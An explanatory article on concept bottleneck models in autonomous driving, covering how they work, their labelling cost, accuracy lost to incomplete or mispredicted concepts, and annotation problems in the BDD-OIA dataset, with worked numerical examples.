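# Concept bottlenecks in autonomous driving: what they cost in labelling and in lost visual information

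## How a concept bottleneck turns an image into a driving decision

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of human-readable facts, called concepts, from an image and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In driving, a concept is a statement such as "traffic light is red" or "obstacle: person", and the answer may be a manoeuvre, a steering angle or a distance to the car ahead. An engineer who wants to know why the network's output was to stop can check which concepts had high scores.

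The main alternative is the end-to-end model, which maps camera input to a driving output with no readable step in between. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, describe such models as strong planners that "remain largely opaque". *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) adds that they are approaching real-world deployment even though their opacity makes them hard to validate and their errors hard to analyse.

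Systems for recognising faces and animals used concept bottlenecks in 2009, before deep learning became dominant, but end-to-end networks later overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its present name and form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. Sawada and Nakamura applied it to street scenes in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022).

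### One street scene, step by step

A car approaches an intersection where the traffic light is red and pedestrians are crossing. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) use this scene in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* to illustrate that only a few of the many objects in view affect what the car should do.

Call the camera image x. It goes into a concept predictor, g, which is usually a large image network whose last layer has one unit for each concept. Koh and colleagues obtain g from an existing network by resizing one layer to the number of concepts and training each unit to match its concept. Sawada and Nakamura build theirs on Faster R-CNN, an object detector already trained on street images. For the intersection, g might output 0.95 for "traffic light is red", 0.90 for "obstacle: person" and values near zero for "road is clear" and "traffic light is green".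 (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.)

A second function, f, turns the scores into an action. The whole model is therefore

y = f(g(x)).

Compared with g, f is tiny. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for birds and a three-layer network for x-rays. A linear f for stopping could add 4 times the red-light score and 4 times the person score, subtract 3, and squash the result to a value between 0 and 1. Here the sum is 3.8 + 3.6 − 3 = 4.4, which becomes a stop score of 0.99. Because f uses only the concept scores, two images with the same scores lead to the same action, even if they look very different.

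Researchers in a neighbouring field, neuro-symbolic AI, often write f by hand as logical rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule in which a green light and a clear road together imply "forward". In the rules reproduced in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), a green light alone implies "forward". A standard concept bottleneck learns the weights of f from examples, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a green light is enough.

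The concepts passed to f can be soft or hard. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), soft concepts are the scores themselves, while hard concepts are 1 for scores of at least 0.5 and 0 for lower scores. Hard concepts are easier to interpret, since 0.95 and 0.55 both mean "yes", but they usually make the model somewhat less accurate.

### The training loss and three ways to use it

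Training requires three things for every example: the image x, the correct action y and a label for each concept c. Once training is over the model needs only the image. Koh and colleagues write the joint training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as a sum over all training images i and concepts j:

L = Σᵢ [ A( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

A measures the error in the action, C measures the error in one concept, and the weight λ sets how much the concept errors count. Sawada and Nakamura use binary cross-entropy for both A and C on street scenes. It is the negative logarithm of the score the model gave the correct answer, so it is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and rises steeply as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

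Suppose that early in training g scores the red light at only 0.10 and the pedestrians at only 0.20. The stop score falls to 0.14, which makes the action penalty 1.95, and the two concept penalties are 2.30 and 1.61. With λ = 1 the total is 5.86, and two thirds of it comes from the concepts. With λ = 0.1 the total is 2.34, and most of it comes from the action, so training does much less to correct the red-light score as long as the car stops.

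Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes:

- **Independent.** g learns concepts from images. Separately, f learns actions from the true concept labels, so its training data contain none of g's mistakes.
- **Sequential.** g learns first, as above. f then learns from g's predictions and can adapt to their errors. If g tends to underrate pedestrians, f can give more weight to a weak pedestrian score.
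- **Joint.** g and f learn together by minimising the loss above, so errors in the action also change how g scores the concepts.

The joint model approaches an ordinary end-to-end model as the weight λ shrinks towards zero, and the sequential model as λ grows without limit.

Sawada and Nakamura chose joint training because it had given the best accuracy in the earlier experiments. However, it makes a concept's score correspond less closely to the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined bottlenecks with just one concept. The independent and sequential versions predicted the target about as well as the concept's true value allows, while the joint version appeared to carry further information about the target.

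### Why the action has to pass through the concepts

An end-to-end model given an image of the intersection outputs only "stop" with a score of 0.99. The cause may have been the red light, the brake lights of the car in front, or something about intersections in general.

A multi-task model outputs "stop" alongside concepts such as "traffic light is red" and "obstacle: person". Xu and colleagues' network is of this type. Its loss is the action loss plus λ times the explanation loss, which is the same form as the joint bottleneck loss, so the two designs differ only in their wiring. In the multi-task model, actions and concepts are parallel outputs of the same internal features, and no connection runs from the concepts to the action. Even accurate concepts may therefore have nothing to do with the decision to stop. If the red-light score is overwritten with zero, the stop score stays at 0.99,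 as Koh and colleagues point out for multi-task models in general.

Newer driving models do not necessarily close this gap. The model in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) feeds the predicted action into the part of the network that produces the reasons, so the reasons depend on the action, the reverse of a bottleneck.

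Recent evidence suggests that the facts or reasoning a driving model states may have little effect on its actions. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to state facts about a scene, such as the traffic light and the free distance ahead, and offered those facts to a driving planner with frozen weights. Training made the facts more accurate, but two learned components that received them as inputs showed no detectable benefit. The paper also cites work on Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes out its reasoning. Small changes to the image altered the car's actions, in some cases causing collisions, while the written rationale stayed the same. In both systems, camera features can reach the action without passing through the stated facts, so neither is a concept bottleneck, which removes that path.

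Removing it makes interventions possible. An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its correct value and lets the model recompute its output. The poorly trained model from before predicted 0.10 for the red light and 0.20 for the pedestrians. Suppose someone looking at the image changes only "traffic light is red", setting it to 1. The sum inside f rises from −1.8 to 1.8 and the stop score from 0.14 to 0.86, so the model now calls for a stop.

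Whether such a correction helps depends on how the model was trained. In the x-ray experiments of Koh and colleagues, the independent bottleneck was slightly less accurate than the others when nobody intervened, but more accurate when true values replaced all ten concepts, as expected, since its f had trained on true values. True concept values made the predictions of a joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse, because its concept units no longer matched their names well.

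Intervening on a concept is harder when f takes raw scores that have not been squashed to the range from 0 to 1, because a raw score has no obvious "correct" value. In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues set it to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. Connecting f to the squashed scores made interventions simpler and more effective, but raised the error rate without intervention from 19.9% to 22.4%.

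An intervention also changes only a number inside the model. It can show that the model would not have stopped if the red-light score had been low, but not what would be safe if the light really were green.

### The BDD-OIA task

Much of the research on concepts in driving uses one dataset, BDD-OIA (BDD Object Induced Actions), which Xu and colleagues published in 2020. It consists of 22,924 five-second dashboard clips from the larger BDD100K collection. The team picked busy scenes, with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, and crowd workers labelled them. The original protocol uses only the last frame of each clip, with 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead uses 15 frames from each clip.

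The task is to identify which of four actions are possible: forward, stop, left and right. More than one can be possible at once, since a driver may be able to stop or move into the left lane. Xu and colleagues merged lane changes with turns because the videos contained few real turns. Each image also has yes-or-no labels for 21 concepts, which the dataset groups by the action they help explain.

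| Action | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Forward | traffic light is green; follow traffic; road is clear |
| Stop or slow down | traffic light is red; traffic sign; obstacle: car; obstacle: person; obstacle: rider; obstacle: others |
| Left turn or lane change | no lane on the left; obstacles on the left lane; solid line on the left; on the left-turn lane; traffic light allows; front car turning left |
| Right turn or lane change | the same six, for the right |

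The model does not have to follow the grouping. Hosseini Azad and colleagues count 33 plausible action-reason pairs, but a bottleneck's f can in principle connect every concept to every action, for a total of 84 pairs.

### How to measure accuracy

F1 is the usual score for yes-or-no predictions. It runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. *Generate-then-Rank* (2026), a paper on goal interpretation for embodied agents, gives the standard formula: F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct "yes" predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses.

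In a hypothetical set of 100 test images, stopping is right in 60. A model finds 50 of these, misses 10 and raises 10 false alarms, so its F1 for "stop" is 100/120, or 0.83. A left turn is possible in only 10 images, of which the model finds 4 and misses 6. It also raises 2 false alarms, so its F1 for left turns is 8/16, or 0.50. Plain accuracy would hide poor performance on left turns, because a model that never allows one is right in 90 of the 100 images even though its F1 for left turns is zero.

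Papers on BDD-OIA report two F1 averages. Mean F1 averages over the action classes, which gives 0.67 in this example. Overall F1 averages over all predictions. Pooling the counts for both actions, as *Generate-then-Rank* does for its own categories, gives 108/136, or 0.79. This is higher than the mean F1 because "stop" is more common and easier. A large gap between the two averages usually means that a model does badly on the rare actions.

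Steering angles and distances are quantities, so F1 does not apply to them. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses a bottleneck to predict both and reports mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of their direction. If the true distances to the car ahead are 40, 21 and 18 metres and the model predicts 38, 22 and 15, the errors are 2, 1 and 3 metres and the MAE is 2 metres. One error of 6 metres and two perfect predictions would also give an MAE of 2 metres, though the two sets of predictions are not equally safe on the road.

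### Two costs

Making a driving decision readable requires extra labels. Labelling 21 concepts in BDD-OIA's training images alone takes 337,722 yes-or-no judgements, on top of 64,328 for the actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes this human effort as the main limit on scaling up bottlenecks that learn from labelled concepts.

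A concept bottleneck also loses visual information. "Obstacle: person" can be true of both a pedestrian five metres away and one fifty metres away, and if no other concept records the distance, f has no proper way to tell them apart. An end-to-end model still has the pixels. Xu and colleagues call end-to-end systems "theoretically optimal" because an intermediate step can discard information about the scene but cannot add any.

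## Two ways the bottleneck loses accuracy

A concept bottleneck can choose the wrong action even when it predicts every concept correctly, because its concept set may be incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something relevant to the decision. It can also choose the wrong action because it predicts a concept incorrectly, which is a concept error. Developers need to know which problem reduces accuracy more, because they would fix an incomplete set by adding concepts and concept errors by improving the predictor or the labels.

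Three quantities separate the losses. A(X) is the accuracy of the best possible decision rule that sees the whole image. A(C) is the accuracy of the best rule that sees only the true concept values, and A(Ĉ) that of the best rule that sees only the predicted values. The total gap is then

A(X) − A(Ĉ) = [A(X) − A(C)] + [A(C) − A(Ĉ)].

The first bracket is the incompleteness loss and the second is the concept-error loss.

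### A worked example: one car ahead

Suppose 24% of scenes have a near car ahead, 16% have a far car and 60% have no car. Stopping is right in 95% of scenes with a near car. Going is right in 90% of scenes with a far car and 95% of scenes with no car. Nothing else in the image helps predict the right action.

A model with access to the distance stops for near cars and otherwise goes. It is right in 0.24 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 94.2% of scenes.

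A model whose only concept is "car ahead" has to treat near and far cars alike. Stopping is right in 61% of the scenes with a car, so the model does best by stopping in all of them. Its overall accuracy is then 0.24 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 81.4%. The incompleteness loss is 12.8 points, all of it from stopping for far cars.

In practice, a detector has to find the car. If it misses 10% of cars, whether near or far, and falsely reports one in 5% of empty scenes, accuracy falls to 77.8%, a concept-error loss of 3.6 points. A perfect detector would recover only those 3.6 points of the 16.4-point gap between this model and one given the distance.

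Adding a second concept, "near or far", raises accuracy to 89.0%, assuming the model gets this concept wrong 15% of the time and again always detects correctly whether a car is there. The concept set is now complete, so the remaining gap of 5.2 points is entirely concept-error loss.

| What the model knows | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always goes) | 72.6% |
| "Car ahead", from the imperfect detector | 77.8% |
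| "Car ahead", always correct | 81.4% |
| "Car ahead", always correct, and "near or far", wrong 15% of the time | 89.0% |
| The true distance | 94.2% |

Richer concepts thus reduce the incompleteness loss, but there is more to label correctly. Each percentage point of error in "near or far" lowers accuracy by about a third of a point. At an error rate of 37%, the new concept no longer improves accuracy, and the best f does not use it. Below that rate, a complete set of concepts with some errors can give higher accuracy than an error-free set that is incomplete. With both the imperfect detector and the imperfect distance concept, accuracy is still 86.0% if the model classifies half of the falsely detected cars as near.

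### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a general statement of the incompleteness loss. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If a model computes the concepts C from the image X, the data processing inequality holds:

I(Y;C) ≤ I(Y;X)

Concepts computed from an image cannot carry more information about the right action Y than the image itself does. They carry the same amount when they are sufficient, meaning that the image adds nothing about Y once the concepts are known. In the example, the distance carries 0.53 bits about the right action, "car ahead" carries 0.29 bits, and the imperfect detector's output carries 0.20 bits.

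Xu and colleagues relied on this theorem when they described end-to-end driving as theoretically optimal. They added that end-to-end predictors are complex and need large datasets and networks.

Even leaving aside the amount of data, lost information lowers accuracy only if it would have changed the decision. If stopping had been right in 60% of the far cases instead of 10%, the distance would still be informative, but a model given the distance would stop for every car anyway.

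The inequality also applies only to concepts that the model computes from its own input, and human labels may use information beyond that input. In BDD-OIA, people labelled whole clips, but the model usually sees only one frame. An annotator can easily see "front car turning left" in a clip even when the single frame doesn't show it. A model given the true labels could then outperform any model that sees only the frame, which would make the measured incompleteness loss negative.

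### What yes-or-no concepts leave out

BDD-OIA's 21 yes-or-no concepts can distinguish 2,097,152 combinations, so the main limitation is what the concepts describe rather than how many there are. Each row below describes two scenes that can have identical concept values, although a careful driver would treat them differently.

| Missing cue | One scene | Another with the same concepts |
|---|---|---|
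| Distance | a braking car 8 metres ahead | a braking car 80 metres ahead |
| Position | a cyclist in the middle of the lane | a cyclist at its edge |
| Motion | a pedestrian stepping into the road | a pedestrian stepping out of it |
| Number | one person on the crossing | a school class on the crossing |
| Occlusion | an empty pavement | a pavement hidden by a parked van |
| Uncertainty | a clear view of an empty road | the same road in low sun |

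The dataset partly covers some of these cues, such as which lane an obstacle is in and whether the car in front is turning. Soft concept scores can also represent uncertainty, but a low score for the presence of a person could mean either that the pavement is visibly empty or that the camera cannot see it.

Concepts in a bottleneck do not have to be yes-or-no. The x-ray concepts of Koh and colleagues were graded, and a driving concept could be a distance in metres. But someone has to supply the values. Adding one yes-or-no concept to BDD-OIA's training images would require 16,082 more judgements, and adding one for each of the six missing cues would require 96,492.

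Finer concepts are also rarer, which makes them harder to learn. "No lane on the left" applies to only 150 clips in BDD-OIA, and splitting it further would leave only a few examples of each kind. Koh and colleagues had this problem with their x-rays, where eight of the 18 clinical concepts were absent from at least 95% of the training images. The network could not learn to predict these eight accurately, and including them made its final grades worse, so the team dropped them.

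### Measuring how complete a concept set is

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned sufficiency into a score. It compares the best accuracy achievable from the concepts with the accuracy of a full model, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of full model − chance)

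With chance at 50%, "car ahead" scores (81.4 − 50) / (94.2 − 50) = 0.71. This may be too high, because a model that always goes is right in 72.6% of scenes. Using that as the baseline lowers the score to 0.41. The choice of baseline matters a lot for driving data, which contain many scenes in which one action is nearly always right.

Yeh and colleagues also show that one missing concept can make all the others useless. In their example, the output is "yes" when an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts are true. A model given all but one of them can do no better than chance, and the completeness score is zero. Judging concepts one at a time is therefore risky, because a concept that looks useless alone may be essential in combination with others.

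Finding the best accuracy from a set of concepts normally means training a model on them. For a single yes-or-no concept and two possible outputs, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves a formula that needs no training. Count "stop" as +1 and "go" as −1. The average right action is 0.22 in scenes with a car and −0.90 in scenes without. The formula weights the sizes of these averages by how common the scenes are:

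½ + ½ (0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.90) = 0.814

This is the 81.4% found above.

Intervening on a trained model by correcting its concepts shows how much accuracy it loses to concept errors. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) does this on synthetic data about robots, built so that the researchers know which concept is missing. In one setting the bottleneck was right 84.5% of the time. Perfect answers for all the concepts it was unsure about raised this to 92.0%, so concept errors had lowered accuracy by at least 7.5 points. The remaining errors have several possible causes, including missing concepts and mistakes the model was confident about. With less reliable answers, accuracy rose only to 86.0% when experts gave them and fell to 83.6% when a language model did.

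Leakage is one of two things that can make it hard to tell the two losses apart. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that a jointly trained bottleneck with an incomplete concept set and a small weight λ on concept prediction passed on information beyond its named concepts. This can make the concept set look more complete than it is.

The bottleneck can also lose accuracy through the function f. The decomposition assumes the best possible f, but most bottlenecks use a linear one. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) argue that a linear f limits accuracy because the true relation between concepts and outputs is often not linear. A linear f can also lead the model to use irrelevant concepts to compensate. Their replacement adds up curves, one for each important concept, and outperformed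 sparse linear bottlenecks in their experiments. If a model still makes many mistakes after someone has corrected all its concepts, f is worth checking before paying for new labels.

### Why a bottleneck can still help

The data processing inequality concerns the best possible predictor, with unlimited data and computation, which real networks don't have. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to what a given class of models can do with it. In their example, an encrypted message in principle contains everything in the plain text, but a language model can predict almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no mutual information but makes a great deal of information usable, so the inequality does not hold for their measure.

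A concept predictor does something similar for a small f, which could do little with raw pixels but can easily use "traffic light is red". This alone does not favour the bottleneck, since a deep end-to-end network can also learn useful features. The bottleneck may have an advantage because its concept labels include the reasons for stopping, which the label "stop" omits.

Koh and colleagues worked out how large the advantage can be in a simple linear setting. They compared an independently trained bottleneck with a standard model by their excess error, the error beyond what is unavoidable. For d input features, k concepts, and noise variances σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the output, the ratio for very large training sets is

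excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 21 concepts and 1,000 input features, the bottleneck's excess error is at most 11% of the standard model's if the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the output. If they are ten times as noisy, the bound rises to 91%, which leaves little guaranteed advantage. The derivation assumes that the output depends on the input only through the concepts, so the incompleteness loss is zero.

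Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, drop that assumption. They too study linear models, with no noise in the output and inputs spread evenly in all d directions. With n training examples, the expected error of the concept model is

R_C = [1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] R_B + n [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] ε

R_B is the error of the same model without concepts, and ε measures the part of the correct rule that the concepts cannot express. The first term is smaller when the concept set is small. The second term is the penalty for an incomplete concept set, and it grows with the number of examples.

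Suppose there are 500 dimensions and 50 concepts, and the whole correct rule has size 1. With 50 training examples, the concept model has the lower error if ε is below about 0.43. With 450 examples, ε has to be below about 0.08. A concept set that reduces error when training data is scarce can therefore increase it when there is more data. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, showed the same pattern, with sets of fewer than 100 concepts doing better with few examples and sets of more than 200 doing better with many.

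The same work examines how noise in a concept affects a linear f. If noise increases one concept's variance by 25%, training shrinks that concept's weight to 80% of its correct value. The noise also distorts the other concepts' weights, so poor labels for "obstacle: person" could change how much the model relies on "traffic light is red".

Theory also suggests that each additional concept increases a bottleneck's expected error on new data. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, found that for a linear network with N inputs, K concepts and M outputs, this error is approximately (M + N)K / 2n, where n is the number of training examples. The error therefore grows in proportion to the number of concepts. A multi-task model can do better or worse, depending on the sizes of its layers and on how many independent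 features underlie the data. The error includes mistakes about the concepts as well as the output, so a higher error does not necessarily mean worse driving decisions. Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, showed that leaving part of the bottleneck without labels lowers the error, again for linear networks.

Experiments with deep networks have had mixed results. On knee x-rays, a sequential bottleneck that Koh and colleagues trained on about a quarter of the data matched a standard model trained on all of it. On bird photographs, the standard model and the joint bottleneck were more accurate than the other bottlenecks at every dataset size.

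A bottleneck that needs fewer images can still need more labels. If one could match a standard model on a quarter of BDD-OIA's images, it would still need 56% more judgements in total, because each image requires 25 instead of 4. That trade makes sense where images are expensive, as in medicine, but not for a carmaker that already has far more video than it can label.

A bottleneck can also reduce errors when backgrounds change between training and testing. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own kind of scenery during training, then shuffled the scenery for the test. The standard model misclassified 63% of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. A feature such as wing colour occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes scenery less useful for predicting it. A bottleneck might likewise help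 a driving model that has learned to stop at anything resembling a city intersection, but only if the concepts do not depend on the same scenery.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), writing for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, also make an argument specific to driving in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They note that checking whether a system fails once in a million cases takes on the order of a million examples. If an accident requires three components to fail together, engineers can test each one separately. If each component fails once in a million cases and the failures are nearly independent, the combined rate is about 1.3 in 10¹⁸, which no feasible amount of end-to-end testing could confirm.

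The argument depends mostly on the components failing almost independently. If heavy rain blinds the camera and the radar at once, the combined failure rate could be many thousands of times higher. The argument also assumes that the system almost never fails when all its components work; the example given of such a failure is a sudden tyre explosion. An incomplete concept set produces this kind of failure, in which every concept is correct but the action is wrong. The proposed components also detect vehicles and judge whether they are dangerously placed, which is much more than "obstacle: car" conveys.

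*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020), an early simulator study, supports the more modest claim that readable intermediate steps can make training easier. It gave a driving model a simplified map of the objects in view, which took an estimated 50 hours to annotate. An end-to-end model called CILRS succeeded twice as often in its best training run as in its worst, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. The model with the simplified map varied less between runs. However, such a map keeps the positions of objects, so it avoids much of the loss from incompleteness that a list of yes-or-no concepts causes.

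Larger driving datasets weaken the case for a bottleneck as an aid to learning, because an incomplete set of concepts still reduces accuracy when examples are no longer scarce. More data alone may not be enough, however, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls for a shift from the quantity of data to its value. Examples of rare situations stay scarce even in very large datasets, and a few well-chosen concepts could still make up for the missing examples.

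## What human labels of driving concepts must get right

A concept bottleneck learns what "obstacle: person" means from the images that annotators gave that label. In BDD-OIA, annotators labelled some images wrongly and used some labels more narrowly than their names suggest. A model trained on these labels learns the annotators' usage, and anyone who reads its concept scores will misunderstand them.

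Xu and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, label all 22,924 five-second clips. Each clip required a yes-or-no answer for each of four actions and 21 concepts, for a total of 573,100 answers.

The team had workers judge which actions were possible instead of taking the actions from the cars' motion sensors, which record only what the driver did. A driver who goes straight on may also have been free to turn. In the 11,236 training images with sensor-based labels, the driver went forward in 6,773 and stopped in 4,258, but turned left in only 111 and right in 94. The workers marked a left turn or left lane change as possible 5,902 times, and a right turn or right lane change 6,541 times.

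How busy the scenes had to be is less clear, because the paper and the dataset's web page give different rules. In the paper, a clip needed several vehicles as well as several pedestrians or cyclists. On the web page, which Xu and colleagues published with the dataset, it needed more than five pedestrians or more than five vehicles, which would also admit a motorway full of cars.

### Objects and causes

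Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two BDD-OIA frames in which pedestrians are crossing in front of the car. In one, the annotators marked "obstacle: person". In the other, they left it unmarked because the car was stopping for a red light. The label therefore records whether a person caused the stop rather than whether a person is on the road.

There is a case for labelling causes. The average BDD-OIA image contains eight pedestrians, so "a person is visible" would be true of almost every image and would barely help determine whether to stop. But causes are harder to label consistently. Xu and colleagues give both the red light and the pedestrians as reasons for slowing down in their own intersection scene, while the annotators of the second frame gave only one reason.

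This convention causes trouble in a bottleneck. If the concept predictor g correctly detects the pedestrians at the red light and scores "obstacle: person" at 0.90, the penalty is 2.30 because the annotators didn't mark that concept, instead of 0.11 if they had. Training teaches g to give pedestrians low scores when the light is red. g then has to infer why the car is stopping, which is part of the decision that the bottleneck was supposed to leave to f.

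It also removes a safeguard. If g mistakenly scores the red light at 0.05 but still scores the pedestrians at 0.90, the invented f from the intersection example gives a stop score of 0.69, and the car stops. If g has learned to score pedestrians at red lights at 0.05, the stop score is 0.07. Training could give the red light a larger weight, but that would not help when g fails to detect it.

*ROAD* (2021), another driving dataset, separates the facts from the decision. Its annotators label each road user, what it is doing and where, all from the vehicle's point of view. A pedestrian crossing ahead gets the same labels whatever colour the light is. This takes much more work per clip, because every label belongs to a box drawn around a road user.

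### Clips, frames and contradictory actions

The annotators labelled five seconds of video, but most models take only the last frame as input. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of two frames that both carry the labels "obstacle: rider" and "stop". In the first, a rider is in front of the car, but in the second the rider is already far away and only the earlier frames explain the label. A network trained on the second frame alone can either ignore the label or learn to predict that riders are obstacles when they are no longer in the way.

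Some clips are marked both "forward" and "stop", which Andolfi and Giunchiglia treat as mutually exclusive. The number of such clips can be estimated from a community-maintained copy of the labels, Voxel51's *BDDOIA Safe/Unsafe Action Dataset for FiftyOne*, which keeps only one action per image. It has 12,491 "forward" images, the same number that Xu and colleagues report, but 9,810 "stop" images instead of 10,432. If the other 622 lost their "stop" mark because they were also marked "forward", about 2.7% of the clips have contradictory labels.

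Whether these are mistakes depends on how the workers understood the question. A driver on a clear road can usually stop, so workers marking every possible action would have marked "stop" on nearly all the "forward" clips. Only about 5% of those clips have a "stop" mark, so most workers seem to have marked "stop" only when the car had to stop.

### Rare concepts and doubtful names

Andolfi and Giunchiglia counted how often each concept occurs in 16,080 training frames. "Traffic light is green" occurs in 34% of them, but four concepts occur in about 1% or less: "obstacle: car" (171 frames), "obstacle: person" (116), "no lane on the left" (100) and a concept about turn lanes (115). Nine of the 21 concepts occur in less than 5% of frames. A predictor that always predicted "no" would be more than 95% accurate on each of those nine.

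Xu and colleagues call the rare turn-lane concept "on the left-turn lane", while Andolfi and Giunchiglia call it "on right turn lane". The counts in Voxel51's copy show that both names refer to the same column of the label files, which has 115 marks in the training set, 16 in the validation set and 23 in the test set, matching the total of 154 that Xu and colleagues report. The same disagreement affects five other columns.

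| Column | Clips marked | Name in 2020 | Name in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 154 | on the left-turn lane | on right turn lane |
| 13 | 885 | traffic light allows (left) | traffic light allows right |
| 14 | 365 | front car turning left | front car turning right |
| 18 | 6,081 | on the right-turn lane | on left turn lane |
| 19 | 4,022 | traffic light allows (right) | traffic light allows left |
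| 20 | 2,161 | front car turning right | front car turning left |

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses the 2020 names, but that doesn't show they are correct. Under those names, the six concepts for the left have 2,536 marks in total and the six for the right have 24,941, although the workers found left and right manoeuvres possible about equally often. Under the 2025 names, the totals are more even, at 13,396 and 14,081, but the reasons that seem to permit a left turn are almost nine times as common as those that seem to permit a right turn.

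A third arrangement would fit the counts better, with reasons that permit a turn in the first six of the twelve columns and reasons against it in the last six. The labels in the first six are all rare, while those in the last six are mostly common. This is only a guess from the totals, and someone would have to check it against the images. In the original documentation, Xu and colleagues say that the concepts for left and right explain why the action is *not* possible, but "traffic light allows" sounds like a reason why it is.

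The obstacle counts also look odd. "Obstacle: rider" is marked 5,255 times and "obstacle: car" only 233 times, which would mean that riders stopped these cars about 23 times as often as other cars did. The example of the departing rider suggests that at least some of the rider labels are correct.

A wrong column name does not reduce the accuracy of a bottleneck with a learned f, because f applies its weights to columns regardless of their names. But an engineer who reads the concept scores will get a false explanation, and one who intervenes may change the wrong concept. A hand-written rule about left-turn lanes would use the wrong data if that column were misnamed.

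### A fixed list or free text

Jing, Xia and colleagues, in *InAction* (2022), object that no finite list of concepts can cover every situation. Their example is "obstacles on the right lane", which BDD-OIA treats as a reason not to turn right, although whether it is one depends on the obstacle's distance and position in the lane. They also noticed that Xu and colleagues' network could predict "traffic light is green", "obstacle: car" and "forward" for the same scene without indicating why the car did not matter.

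Xu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that developers can add unusual cases, such as a broken tree limb, as they come up, although each addition requires more labelling for what may be a very rare concept.

*InAction* also objects that different annotators explain the same scene differently, particularly when it is complicated, as BDD-OIA's scenes are by design. Jing and colleagues therefore supplement the human labels with visual patterns that their model learns by itself.

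They also tested their model on the Pedestrian Situated Intent (PSI) dataset, which has 110 videos of about 15 seconds each. Every frame has one of three labels ("maintain speed", "slow down" or "stop"), and annotators explain the driving decisions in their own words. An annotator can therefore mention that a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, even if the dataset's designers didn't think of that.

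Free text is harder to use in a bottleneck, which needs the same concepts for every image. Someone must decide whether "she's about to cross" and "pedestrian near the kerb" mean the same thing. When annotators don't mention a fact, it is also hard to tell whether it was absent or may have seemed too obvious to mention. Xu and colleagues preferred a fixed list because it avoids the ambiguity of text and needs less training data than a system that generates sentences. PSI is also much smaller than BDD-OIA, with about 28 minutes of video compared with almost 32 hours.

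### Agreement and cost

Xu and colleagues do not report what the labelling cost or how often their workers agreed, so the error rate of BDD-OIA's labels is unknown. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that 12% of the animal images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, have a wrong label. They expect concept labels to be wrong more often.

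The usual remedy for labelling errors is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If three workers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The chance that all 21 concept labels for a clip are correct then rises from 11% with one worker to 55% with three. At a hypothetical five seconds per answer, labelling BDD-OIA with three workers would take about 2,400 hours instead of 800.

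A majority vote does not correct mistakes that the workers share. If all three workers leave out pedestrians at red lights, the team pays three times as much for the same wrong label. Clearer instructions would help more, and would cost little if the team wrote them before labelling began.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes statistical methods, the earliest from 1979, that jointly estimate the true labels and each annotator's reliability. The methods can separate an annotator's consistent bias from random slips, and later versions also estimate how difficult each item is. All of them need several people to label at least some of the same items.

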